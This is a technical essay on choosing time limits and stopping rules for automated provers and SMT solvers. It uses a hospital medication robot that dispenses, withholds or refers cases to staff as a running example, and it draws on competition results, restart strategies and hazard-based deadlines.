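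Horvitz and Klein were aware of this problem and also give a formula for any number of further paths, which adds up the chances of stopping at each one. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on learning agents that choose how much to compute before they act, gives the correct general comparison. At each step, the value of the situation is either the value of stopping now or the value of the situation one step later minus the cost of that step, whichever is larger. If there is a last permitted step, one can calculate these values by working backwards from it. The robot should therefore keep searching if *some* later stopping point is worth the wait, even if the next step isn't.

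### Referral as a third action

The robot can also refer the case to a member of staff. Suppose that the person always decides correctly, and that referral carries a loss of 5 (also an invented number) for the person's time and the patient's wait. Referral is then better than withholding when $10p > 5$, which means the belief is above 0.5, and better than dispensing when $100(1-p) > 5$, which means the belief is below 0.95. The robot should refer the case when its belief is between 0.5 and 0.95.

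People also make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly in 10% of cases, whether or not the drug is permitted, the expected loss from referral becomes

$$5 + 0.1 \times [100(1-p) + 10p].$$

At a belief of 0.68, this is $5 + 0.1 \times (32 + 6.8) \approx 8.9$. Withholding costs less, at 6.8, so it is now the better choice.

| Belief that the drug is permitted | Dispense | Withhold | Refer, no human error | Refer, 10% human error |
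|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70 | 3.0 | 5 | 12.3 |
| 0.68 | 32 | 6.8 | 5 | 8.9 |
| 0.84 | 16 | 8.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 0.97 | 3 | 9.7 | 5 | 6.3 |

With a 10% error rate, referral is best only between about 0.79 and 0.93. The reordering heuristic would therefore change the decision, because the robot should refer at 0.84 but withhold at 0.68. Referral would be best at 0.68 only if the error rate were below about 5%.

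The kind of error matters at least as much as the rate. At a belief of 0.68, human error adds 3.9 to the cost of referral, and 3.2 of that comes from approving forbidden drugs. If the reviewer wrongly refused 10% of permitted drugs but approved only 1% of forbidden ones, referral would cost 6.0, which is again less than withholding. The cost of withholding also varies between patients. If a patient urgently needs the drug and withholding it would cost 60 instead of 10, referral to an error-free reviewer is better than withholding at any belief above 0.08.

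The two thresholds go back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for programs that sort items into two classes. In the version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), each error costs 1, declining to answer costs $c$, and the program should decline whenever the probability it assigns to either class lies between $c$ and $1-c$. Later work on "learning to defer" drops the fixed cost. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag let the cost of deferral depend on the case and on the expert's decision. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) defines this cost as the expert's error plus a penalty, much like the sum above.

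A fail-closed robot differs from all of these because it never dispenses on a belief, however strong. After a time-out it can only withhold or refer, and with an error-free reviewer it should refer every case above 0.5. The option to refer also limits the value of further searching. At 0.68, finishing the search would save 6.8 if the robot could otherwise only withhold, but only 5 if it could refer the case. The robot doesn't necessarily have to choose between searching and referring, since the search can continue while the case waits for a person.

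### Why a failed search for a proof is different

Horvitz and Klein's belief rises during the search because the program is looking for a counterexample and not finding one. A prover that looks for a proof and doesn't find one provides evidence in the opposite direction. Let $r$ be the probability that the prover gets this far without success when the conclusion *does* follow. Then

$$P(\text{follows} \mid \text{no proof yet}) = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)}.$$

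With the same prior of 0.3, and a prover that would by now have proved 80% of the true conclusions ($r = 0.2$), the belief falls to $0.06 / 0.76 \approx 0.08$. So a time-out raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.68 if the model finder timed out, and lowers it to 0.08 if the prover did. If both time out, and each would by now have settled 80% of the cases it could ever settle, the two effects cancel and the belief stays at 0.3.

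Janota's results on algebraic laws fit this pattern. About 37% of all the implications hold, but none of those that Vampire left unresolved do.

The evidence from a failed model finder is also limited in first-order logic, because some false conclusions have only infinite counterexamples. If a tenth of them do, $q$ never falls below 0.1, and at a prior of 0.3 the belief can't rise above 0.81 however long the model finder runs. A finite model finder always fails on the hospital's four original rules, so its failure there is no evidence at all.

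Second, nobody can measure the searched fraction in first-order logic. The matrix method works there too, but Horvitz and Klein point out that the search space can keep growing as the program applies general rules to more objects. In the hospital search, each round introduces another clinician, so the program has no fixed total of which it could have searched 40%. Horvitz and Klein also say that resolution gives no indication of how close it is to finishing, even in propositional logic. Modern propositional solvers have a similar problem. *Online Estimation of SAT Solving Runtime* (Haim and Walsh, 2009) explains that these solvers learn new clauses as they run, which changes the problem, and that they restart, which creates a new search tree. Haim and Walsh instead use machine learning to predict the remaining runtime from the solver's early behaviour.

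The designer could apply Bayes' rule to elapsed time instead of a fraction, given records of how often searches that would eventually find a proof are still running after ten or sixty seconds. But such records omit true conclusions that no program or person has proved, so the estimate of $r$ is probably too low, and so is the resulting belief.

Taken literally, the calculation implies that a robot whose prover has failed for a long time should withhold the drug without referring the case to anyone. At a belief of 0.08, withholding has an expected loss of 0.8, compared with 5 for referral. But the calculation treats each case separately. A pharmacist who looks at one of the hospital's time-outs might correct rule 2, which would prevent many others. It therefore makes sense to refer at least a sample of long failures, even when the benefit to a single case wouldn't justify it.

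### Learned stopping rules

Since the fraction of the search already completed is unavailable, researchers in most later work use past searches to learn to recognise hopeless ones. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2001), which Horvitz also worked on, describes training models to predict how long a solver would run and using them to decide when to abandon a randomised search and start again.

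In *Machine learning for first-order theorem proving*, Bridge, Holden and Paulson (2014) trained a program to choose one of five search strategies for the prover E, or to decline the problem, in full first-order logic. On 1,530 test problems with a limit of 100 seconds each, the version that always tried found 827 proofs in 73,549 seconds. The version that could decline found 700 proofs in 22,003 seconds, which was 15% fewer proofs in 70% less time. The extra searching took about 406 seconds per additional proof, compared with 31 seconds per proof for the version that could decline. Whether an additional proof justifies 406 seconds of searching depends on how much the proof matters, and in a hospital it might.

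The learned program got most of its information from features of the problem itself, such as the number and length of its clauses, and measurements taken after the search had started added little. A system could therefore refer some cases to a person immediately instead of after a time-out. However, "hopeless" means that none of the five strategies found a proof within 100 seconds, which does not show that the conclusion was false.

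Recent work mostly concerns language models that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, use a rule very close to the one from the 1980s. After each failed attempt, their system estimates the probability $\hat{q}$ that the next attempt will succeed and its cost $\hat{c}$, and makes that attempt only if

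$$\hat{q} - \lambda\hat{c} > 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is a price on computing that the user sets. The estimate of $\hat{q}$ depends on the number of failures so far, how similar the failed proofs are to each other, and how varied their error messages are. The rule looks only one attempt ahead, but this does less harm here than in the hospital example. If each failure makes success on the next attempt less likely, and attempts cost about the same, then an attempt that isn't worth making won't have a worthwhile one after it.

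Rögnvaldsson and colleagues tested the rule on 43 problems from a university mathematics competition, using proof attempts they had generated beforehand. A fixed limit on attempts solved 44.0% of the problems with 28.1 million units of computing, and the learned rule solved 43.7% with 20.0 million. Averaged over the range of solve rates, the learned rule used 28.2% less computing, and 24.1% less when they repeated the test with 16 other splits of the problems into training and test sets. Counting the failures alone saved 13.4%. A system with perfect information about each problem's difficulty would have saved 71.9%.

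Two other systems let cost guide the search itself. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, score unfinished proofs partly by how much the remaining steps are likely to cost. On problems from the same competition, their system cost 34% less than a strong alternative and solved 96% of the problems, compared with 80% for the alternative. *Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) examines failed proofs from grind, a proof-search tool built into Lean, that a different choice at one step would have rescued. Learned rules for predicting that choice did worse than picking one at random. Trying the candidates in random order until one worked rescued about 96% of these proofs, after an average of 1.6 tries. The paper recommends running the ordinary tool first and using learning to decide when extra tries are worth the time.

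*LeanProgress* (2025), which trains a model to predict how many steps remain in a proof, comes closest to replacing the missing fraction. But the training examples come from finished proofs, and a conclusion that doesn't follow has no correct number of remaining steps. A low prediction may help a prover choose where to search next, but treating it as evidence that a proof exists would be risky.

The same question arises for reasoning models, which are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) proves that stopping at a fixed level of confidence can be arbitrarily worse than the best stopping rule. The proof uses two unfinished answers that are currently equally unlikely to be right. One will become right after one more step and the other never will, but a confidence threshold treats them identically. The same objection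 applies to referring every case with a belief between 0.5 and 0.95, because one of those searches may be a second away from finishing.

Ehab and colleagues train a model to compare the value of stopping with that of continuing. For one small reasoning model, this shortened the reasoning on school arithmetic by 59%, while accuracy fell from 88.7% to 88.0%. On much harder competition problems, it shortened the reasoning by only 7%, presumably because most of that reasoning was useful.

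An independent comparison, *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to early stopping in general. It tested ten other methods on five models and eight sets of questions, counting the computation used to decide whether to stop, and found that no method was consistently best. On mathematics and science questions, one model scored 82.4% with its full reasoning, but would have scored 89.4% if stopped with hindsight at the first of twelve preset lengths that gave a right answer. Some of that gap is luck, since twelve chances will produce some right answers by accident.

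A long run is some evidence that a reasoning model will fail, as it is with a prover. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared people and reasoning models on the same visual puzzles. People's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, which suggests that they gave up early on some puzzles they weren't going to solve. The models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones.

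A longer budget can also make a reasoning model's answer worse. Nguyen and colleagues found that after a model had reached a right answer, answers taken from later in the same reasoning were wrong between 0.8% and 20.6% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. A sound prover can stop once it has found a proof, so the only drawbacks of a longer budget are the delay and the extra computing.

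## What experiments show about provers under time limits

More time usually helps a prover little after the first few seconds or minutes. Much of the evidence comes from CASC, an annual competition in which automatic provers attempt the same problems on identical computers. Sutcliffe's *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (2026) describes the latest edition, held in July 2026 with 23 systems. The rules require a limit of at least 120 seconds per problem, and the limit in the first-order division was 180 seconds, according to a TPTP run log (2026). Vampire won every division, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026).

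Results from the previous edition, CASC-30 in July 2025, indicate how early Vampire finds most of its answers. The solved counts and average times below come from TPTP. A TPTP (2025) run log shows a limit of 240 seconds for higher-order problems. TPTP's logs for an arithmetic problem and a non-theorem (a problem whose conclusion does not follow) show a limit of 120 seconds.

| CASC-30 division | Limit | Solved by Vampire 5.0 | Average time per solved problem | Solved problems that can have needed over half the limit |
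|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theorems | 240 s | 449 of 500 | 6.44 s | At most 24 |
| First-order theorems with arithmetic | 120 s | 131 of 150 | 4.40 s | At most 9 |
| First-order non-theorems | 120 s | 110 of 150 | 1.31 s | At most 2 |

The last column follows from the averages. The 449 higher-order proofs took about 2,892 seconds in total, so at most 24 of them took over 120 seconds each. Halving the limit to 120 seconds would have lost less than 6% of the proofs, if Vampire had run the same way for those 120 seconds. The 51 failures probably took far more time than the successes, with a total of 12,240 seconds if they all ran to the limit.

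These are elapsed times on eight-core processors. Vampire's average higher-order proof used 39 seconds of processor time, so a robot with a single core might need most of a minute for a proof that took six seconds in the competition.

Sutcliffe and Christian Suttner named the pattern in 2001, in *Evaluating General Purpose ATP Systems*. They plotted each prover's solutions in order of the time taken. The curve stays low for most of the solutions and then turns sharply upwards. They called this turn the Peter Principle Point, after the joke that companies promote people until they reach a job they can't do. Beyond it, a linear increase in time or computing power does not produce significantly more solutions. This is roughly what to expect if the search space grows exponentially. If each further step of a proof multiplies the number of candidates by ten, searching ten times as much gets only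 one step further.

The curve was even steeper in Janota's tests of Vampire on algebraic laws, where the last 600-second search added only 0.03% of the proofs.

Longer time limits help much more with some kinds of query. SMT-COMP's *AUFBVDTLIA (Single Query Track)* (2025) reports results for SMT solvers on 784 queries that mix quantifiers ("every" and "some") with arrays, data types and integer arithmetic. The winner, cvc5, solved 387 of them within a limit of 1,200 seconds and timed out on 357. The solved queries took about 188 seconds on average, so at least 53 of them must have taken more than 30 seconds. Under a 30-second limit copied from easier queries, cvc5 would lose at least an eighth of its answers.

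Changing the prover can also matter more than changing the limit. In CASC-30's main first-order division, Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of 500 problems, taking an average of 6.6 seconds each, while Connect++ solved 102, taking an average of 67 seconds each. Connect++ might well have solved more with a longer limit, but it seems unlikely that it would have caught up within any practical limit.

### Heavy tails and restarts

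A solver's running time can vary widely on a single problem, which an average over many problems does not show. Many solvers choose at random between options that their rules of thumb rate equally. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues ran such solvers many times on the same problem. Some runs finished almost at once and others took thousands of times longer. The average time did not stabilize as they added runs, because an occasional extremely long run raised it again.

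They called these running times heavy-tailed. If $T$ is the running time, the chance of a run longer than $t$ falls off only as a power of $t$:

$$P(T > t) \approx C\,t^{-\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 2.$$

For $\alpha \le 1$, even the average is infinite. A search of a finite space has to end, so for real solvers the formula holds only over some range of times. The usual explanation is that a bad early choice commits the solver to an enormous region with no solution, which it then searches thoroughly. A solver that restarts with different random choices will probably avoid that region.

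Suppose a solver's running time $T$, in seconds, is always at least 1, and $P(T > t) = t^{-1/2}$ for $t \ge 1$. The average running time is then infinite. If the solver restarts whenever a run reaches 4 seconds, half of the runs succeed by then, since $4^{-1/2} = 0.5$. The average run lasts 3 seconds, including those cut short, and it takes two runs on average to succeed, so the expected total is 6 seconds.

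In *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (1998), Gomes, Selman and Kautz ran a solver on one logistics planning problem and restarted it after a fixed number of backtracks, the points where it undoes a choice. With a cutoff of 16 backtracks, fewer than 1% of runs succeeded, but the solver needed an average of only about 1,900 backtracks across all runs to solve the problem. With a cutoff of 128,000, about a third of runs succeeded, and the average total was about 300,000.

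Restarts can also do harm. If a query always takes about 10 seconds, a solver that restarts every 4 seconds never answers it. A prover that makes no random choices gains nothing from restarting, because it repeats the same search.

The best cutoff depends on the distribution of running times, which the designer usually doesn't know. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman solved this problem in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993) with a fixed sequence of cutoffs that works for any distribution:

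$$1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, \ldots$$

To extend the sequence, copy everything so far and then add a run twice as long as the longest one. From "1" this gives "1, 1, 2", and from that "1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4". As a formula, the $i$-th cutoff is

$$t_i = \begin{cases} 2^{k-1} & \text{if } i = 2^k - 1, \\ t_{\,i - 2^{k-1} + 1} & \text{if } 2^{k-1} \le i < 2^k - 1. \end{cases}$$

For example, $t_3 = 2$ because $3 = 2^2 - 1$. For $i = 6$ we have $k = 3$, so $t_6 = t_{6-4+1} = t_3 = 2$. Then $t_7 = 4$ because $7 = 2^3 - 1$.

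The first seven runs are four of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length gets 4 of the 12 units of time. The solver therefore never spends most of its time on a bad cutoff. In the example above, with a unit of one second, the first 15 runs take 32 seconds. The chance that the query is still unsolved by then is 2.2%, compared with 18% for a single uninterrupted run and 0.4% for restarts every 4 seconds. So the sequence does worse than a well-chosen cutoff but needs no knowledge of the distribution. Luby and colleagues proved that if the best possible strategy takes an expected time of $\ell$, their sequence takes at most a constant times $\ell \log \ell$, and that no other strategy can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement on this without knowing the distribution.

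### Schedules and portfolios

First-order provers get a similar benefit by changing their strategy as well as their random choices. A strategy is a full set of settings, such as which formulas to combine first and which to discard. In the log for the non-theorem, Vampire had 120 seconds and seven cores, and it gave one of its first strategies only 159 million processor instructions, which is probably a fraction of a second. Vampire then moves on to the next strategy in a prepared list called a schedule, which is a portfolio whose strategies run in turn.

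Different provers also fail on different problems. CASC-30 included 1,000 problems from Sledgehammer, a tool that passes steps of a person's proof to automatic provers. Vampire 4.9 solved 441 of them, and the prover E solved 429, including 36 that no other entrant solved. A system that tried Vampire and then E would have solved at least 477. With cvc5, which solved only 294 by itself, the system would have solved at least 13 more.

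*SMTgazer* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to use several SMT solvers. A selector predicts the best solver for a query and runs only that one, so a wrong prediction can cause a time-out. A parallel portfolio runs several solvers at once, and each one adds to the computing power needed. A schedule runs solvers one after another, so it needs only one processor, but a query that the early solvers fail on has to wait for a later one.

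The paper gives two queries from the same application as an example. Yices solved the first in 2.4 seconds and the second in 304, while Bitwuzla took 3.8 and 175. Z3 and cvc5 timed out on both. Running Yices for 10 seconds and then Bitwuzla for up to 200 would solve the first query in 2.4 seconds and the second in 185, faster than Yices alone.

SMTgazer learns from past queries which solvers to run, in what order, and for how long. It sorts the queries into groups by 189 measurable features, then looks for the schedule that minimises total running time in each group. Across six sets of queries from real applications, it left 69% fewer queries unsolved than Sibyl, the strongest selector in the comparison. However, the training and test queries came from the same sets, so a system that starts to receive a new kind of request might lose much of this advantage until somebody retrains it.

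### When renaming a variable causes a time-out

Renaming the variables in a query or reordering its rules can affect whether a solver finishes in time, even though neither changes what follows from the rules, because solvers often break ties by name or position. Engineers who use SMT solvers to verify software call this problem instability. CASC's organisers shuffle the formulas and reverse equations at random so that no prover gains or loses from the original layout.

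A tool called Mariposa measures the instability of solver queries. It makes many variants of a query by renaming, reordering and changing the random seed, then runs the solver on each with a default limit of 60 seconds. A query that succeeds in some variants and fails in others counts as unstable.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, investigated the causes by hand in 11 queries that had been unstable with the solver Z3. They found a specific, fixable cause for every one:

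- Six were due to bugs in Z3. Three patches fixed all six, and Z3 now includes them.
- Two were due to unsuitable settings. Z3 has 657 parameters that users can set from the command line.
- Three were due to the user's hints about when to apply a general rule. Z3 treated the hints as its specification says, but not as the users expected.

One of the queries with unsuitable settings has only 14 lines and four variables. Its running time depended heavily on one number in a redundant condition, although that condition can't affect the answer. By default, Z3 translated the whole query into propositional logic. With a setting that prevented this translation, Z3 finished instantly whatever the number was. In another query, from a project to verify distributed systems, the random seed determined whether Z3 quickly found a proof or quickly returned "unknown".

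Mariposa classed only six of the 11 queries as unstable, three of which came from its own benchmark. It classed the other five as unsolvable. Every variant of three of these five timed out at 60 seconds, but Z3 solved the three queries in less than a second after the bug fixes. This is an exception to the rule that more time gains little, although the gain came from the repair rather than from waiting. Running several shuffled copies of a query side by side is otherwise an easy precaution, but it would not have helped with these three.

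The measured rate of instability also depends on the time limit. Suppose the variants of a query take between 50 and 70 seconds. The query looks unsolvable with a limit of 40 seconds, unstable with 60, and stable with 100. Cebeci and colleagues therefore want a measure that doesn't depend on the limit, such as whether the running times fall into two separate clusters.

They conjecture that most of the instability engineers meet comes from mistakes like these and not from the difficulty of logic itself. Eleven out of eleven is encouraging, but they did not choose the queries systematically, and those from Mariposa's benchmark were among its simpler ones. Each query also took several days of work, after months of training. So the study is good evidence that fixable causes are common enough to look for, though it is only weak evidence about what share of time-outs they explain.

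For an authorisation system, instability means that two requests with the same meaning can get different treatment. The hospital robot might dispense a drug on Monday and refer the same request to a person on Tuesday because somebody re-sorted the rules overnight. A new version of the solver can have the same effect, as Amazon found with its access policy checker. A system that stores each proof can at least recheck an old proof instead of searching for it again, as long as the rules and facts the proof uses haven't changed.

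### Stopping with most of the hour left

A prover can also stop long before its time limit. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a program that determines whether one algebraic law implies another, the same kind of question the Equational Theories Project addresses. Rózsa solved 199 of 200 problems in a competition that allowed an hour per problem and required a proof or counterexample that Lean could check. In a rerun on Kissas's own computers, the median time was 2.8 seconds, and 95% of the problems took less than 10 seconds.

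On the remaining problem, Rózsa stopped after 186.5 seconds with about 3,416 seconds unused. It works through a fixed list of searches, alternating between proofs and counterexamples, and each search has its own limits on time and on the number of formulas or tables. When the list ends, the program stops without retrying any search at higher limits. One proof search ended at its cap of about 100,000 recorded steps with 6,644 pairs of equations unprocessed. Raising the overall limit beyond five minutes would have made no difference.

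Another of the searches could not have succeeded with any time limit. Rózsa spent 25 seconds trying to prove that combining $a$ with $b$ always gives $b$, an intermediate law from which the answer would have followed. Kissas later found a counterexample with only two elements, in which combining $a$ with $b$ gives whichever element is not $b$. Rózsa had looked for counterexamples to the original question but not to the intermediate law. This analysis leaves the original question open, because the conclusion could still hold even though the intermediate law does not.

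Kissas also tested Rózsa on 821 false implications, of which 819 are known to have no finite counterexample. Rózsa solved 147, always using the same infinite structure or its mirror image. It spent most of its time on this set on searches that could not succeed, and the median time per problem was 121 seconds. Of 200 true implications that the Equational Theories Project had linked only by long chains of known results, Rózsa solved 197, usually in about 3 seconds.

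Provers that select rules in advance can have a similar problem. In a run log from TPTP, the prover Leo-III received 350 rules and discarded 198 of them as probably irrelevant. It then searched until the competition's software stopped it at 180 seconds. If the proof needed one of the discarded rules, more time would not have helped unless Leo-III had later restored it. A designer should therefore record which limit ended each unresolved search, because a search that ran for the full hour needs a different repair from one that reached an internal cap after three minutes.

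### Language-model provers and their budgets

Provers based on language models usually have a spending limit. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested a simple system in which a language model edits a Lean file, reads the errors that Lean returns, and tries again. When an attempt fails, a model summarises what it has learned and the work continues from that summary, until a separate checker accepts the proof or the money runs out.

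With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, every solvable one in the collection. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 90 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams, and 78 of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. It settled eight of 236 targets listed as open.

The results on the settled conjectures follow the same curve of diminishing returns as older provers:

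| Model in h1 | Cap per problem | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | About $0.30 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $4.89 | 64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $25 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $150 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Under $9 | 66 |

Raising the budget 16-fold produced 14 more solutions with DeepSeek, and raising it sixfold produced seven more with Gemini. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same 66 solutions with about a third of the spending cap, so here too a better prover helped more than a bigger budget.

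In contrast to the work of the 1990s on restarts, Moalla and colleagues found that extending one attempt could cost less than starting several fresh ones for five open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A likely reason is that h1 keeps its partial proofs and its notes on failed approaches, whereas a plain restart discards them. Some successes came very late, and the longest accepted attempt took 95 hours of active work. But fresh attempts solved some problems that a single long run had failed to solve.

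Some of h1's most useful results were refutations. Several formal statements had unexpectedly short disproofs because whoever wrote them had left out a condition. A hospital could benefit from checking its rules in the same way, which might well have exposed the mistake in rule 2.

Lean checks every proof, so a wrong guess by the language model costs money but can't produce a false authorisation. These systems are too slow and expensive to decide routine requests while a patient waits. They seem better suited to unresolved cases that the robot has already refused and referred to a person.

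### Queries that the benchmarks leave out

These success rates don't estimate how often a deployed system would time out, because CASC chooses problems by difficulty. TPTP rates each problem from 0 (easy) to 1 (unsolved), and CASC prefers those between 0.21 and 0.99, because problems that every prover or no prover can solve don't help rank the provers. A hospital's requests might nearly all be easier than these problems, or might include a few that are much harder.

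The theorem and non-theorem divisions separate problems by whether the conclusion follows, and Vampire runs with different settings in each division. An authorisation system doesn't know in advance whether a conclusion follows, so it has to divide its budget between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. Because benchmark problems are sorted this way, they also can't be used to estimate the prior probability that a request is permitted, which the calculations with Bayes' rule require.

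Provers tend to do better on problems that their developers could practise on. CASC-30's main first-order division included 43 problems that were new to the TPTP library. Vampire 5.0 solved 33 of these (77%), compared with 422 of the other 457 (92%). E solved 37% of the new problems and 76% of the others. The new problems may have been harder, and 43 is a small number, but a designer should probably expect some drop on unfamiliar queries. Rózsa solved 2,469 practice problems without a failure, but Kissas notes that he had used them during development, so the perfect score shows only that later changes broke nothing.

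Competition problems are also already written as formulas. In a deployed system, somebody has to translate a regulation and a patient's record into logic, and if they make a mistake, the prover may quickly give a correct answer to the wrong question.

Benchmarks score each problem separately, and CASC limits how many very similar problems it uses. A deployed system sends its prover thousands of queries that share the same rules, so a single fault like the one in rule 2 can make a large share of them time out, even if the prover did well in competition.

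## From a requirement in words to a time limit

Experimenters set the solver limits of 60, 120 or 180 seconds for their own convenience, without regard to how long a patient can wait. A hospital is more likely to start with a requirement in words, such as "the check must finish before the patient comes to harm" or "the check must not keep the nurse waiting". Published proposals for robots that reason about permission are not much more specific. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, expect provers to give "sufficiently fast answers" with up to about four million formulas. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, the paper on LogiKEy, ask for "reasonable performance" on example queries. Neither paper gives a limit in seconds. A general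 method can understandably omit one because the right limit depends on the use, but a hospital needs one to test whether its system is fast enough.

### Deadlines that come from hazards

Car engineers derive their time limits from hazards. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault-tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a hazardous event that could follow from it. If a fault makes the power steering pull to one side, for instance, the interval might end when the car could first leave its lane. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, explain that the car's safety mechanisms must detect the fault and react to it within this interval:

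$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{react}} < t_{\text{hazard}}.$$

Spreading a function over many components makes the left-hand side longer, according to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024). Every network connection between a hospital robot, its prover and a nurse's pager would also lengthen it.

The reaction has to bring the car into a safe state. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) gives two examples, handing control to the driver and stopping in a safe location. Some systems, which engineers call fail-operational, have no safe state and must keep operating after a fault. A hospital robot can be in either position, because leaving the drug in the cabinet is safe only while the patient can wait. If the drug is urgent, somebody has to decide before the deadline.

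*Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adapts these intervals to networks of connected devices, and requires the reaction to end in a state that the parties agreed on beforehand. For a prover, the search corresponds to detection, and a person's response to the reaction. The comparison isn't exact, since an unresolved query is not a fault, and people's response times probably vary far more than those of electronic circuits.

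*A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) says that ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide the interval into its parts but gives very little guidance on how. The standard's volume of guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), does include a timing model for one example control system. With a prover, it makes sense to work backwards from the harm and give the search whatever time is left, because the search is easier to shorten than the time a nurse spends walking.

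### Sixty seconds before harm

Suppose an infusion pump is about to run out of a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, and the robot asks its prover whether it may load a new syringe. The numbers here are only illustrative. Harm could begin 60 seconds after the request. A nurse needs 25 seconds to respond to an alert and decide, and then 10 seconds to load the syringe. The designers keep 5 seconds in reserve for network delays and for a solver that stops late. The search may therefore take

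$$60 - 25 - 10 - 5 = 20 \text{ seconds}.$$

The inputs should be close to the worst case, not averages. If 25 seconds were the median response time, half of all responses would take longer, and the reserve would cover only some of them. The 60 seconds should be short enough for the most fragile patient the rule covers, as the car standard uses the shortest time to a hazardous event. If harm could begin after 40 seconds, no time would be left for the search, and the hospital would have to call the nurse immediately or authorise such cases in advance.

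Strictly speaking, the 20 seconds is a deadline for calling the nurse, and the prover can keep searching while the nurse responds. A proof that arrives at 30 seconds still leaves the robot time to load the syringe itself. The robot could call the nurse at the start of every search, which would allow 45 seconds of searching, but then every request would interrupt somebody. Calling before the 20-second deadline may still be a good idea. If nearly all the proofs that are ever found arrive within 5 seconds, calling at that point causes few extra interruptions and gives the nurse 40 seconds to respond instead of 25.

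### When referrals take up too much staff time

Suppose the robot handles 500 requests a day and the prover settles 92% of them within the 20-second limit. The other 40 go to a nurse. Each takes the nurse about three minutes, including the time to record the decision and return to the interrupted work. That adds up to about two hours of work a day.

If the hospital can spare only one hour, it can turn this into a requirement for the prover. With $N$ requests a day, $m$ minutes per referral and $W$ minutes of staff time, the share $s$ that the prover settles must satisfy

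$$N(1-s)\,m \le W, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge 1 - \frac{W}{Nm} = 1 - \frac{60}{500 \times 3} = 0.96.$$

A tester can check this, unlike "reasonable performance", though it takes a fair number of queries. A prover that settles 92 of 100 test queries might settle anywhere from about 85% to 96% in the long run, which would mean between 20 and 75 referrals a day.

The number of referrals also affects how quickly people respond. If the 40 cases arrive at random over an eight-hour day and one nurse handles them all, that nurse is busy with referrals for a quarter of the time. About 10 of the 40 therefore arrive while the nurse is still dealing with an earlier one. Unless the nurse can break off, many of those 10 will wait longer than 25 seconds, and the calculation that produced the 20-second limit no longer holds for them. The hospital could respond in several ways:

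| Change | Referrals a day | Staff time a day | Referrals that arrive while no nurse is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Correct a rule that causes 25 of the time-outs | 15 | 45 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| Run a second solver alongside, which settles half of the remaining cases | 20 | 1 hour | 2 or 3 |
| Assign a second nurse | 40 | 2 hours | About 1 |

A second nurse makes the response times dependable again but doesn't reduce the work. Correcting a faulty rule does both, if there is one. Mistakes like the one in the hospital's rule 2 make this plausible, so a designer should look for one before hiring anybody. Benzmüller and colleagues similarly suggest reconsidering previous choices, such as the choice of logic, if reasoning is slow while people are still writing the rules.

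The table omits a longer search because the hazard deadline rules it out, and provers usually gain little from extra time anyway. If the robot succeeds and requests triple to 1,500 a day, the prover will have to settle a larger share of them, 97.3%, to keep referrals at 40 a day.

### A one-second limit in practice

For many checks, a late answer creates no hazard and only keeps a person or program waiting. Amazon, for example, allows 30 seconds for checks of access policies. The discussions around Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++, show in unusual detail how engineers chose such a limit and what went wrong with it.

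Clang includes an analyser that warns programmers of possible bugs. For each warning, it can use the SMT solver Z3 to check whether the program could reach the suspected bug, and it drops the warning if Z3 proves that it couldn't. The analyser sorts related warnings into groups and shows at most one from each. Every query had a limit of 15 seconds, but a group could contain hundreds of slow queries. One group had about 500, which could take more than an hour and produce at most one warning.

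*Taming Z3 query times*, a proposal by an engineer at the software company Sonar, started from the requirement that no group of queries should take more than about a second. The engineer measured queries from more than 200 software projects and found that they usually took no more than 50 milliseconds. The proposal allowed each query 300 milliseconds and abandoned a group once its queries had taken 700 milliseconds in total, so the last query could bring the total to about one second. In a simulation with 471,489 groups, these limits reduced total solver time from 4.21 hours to 1.64 hours and changed the result for only 277 groups, or 0.059%.

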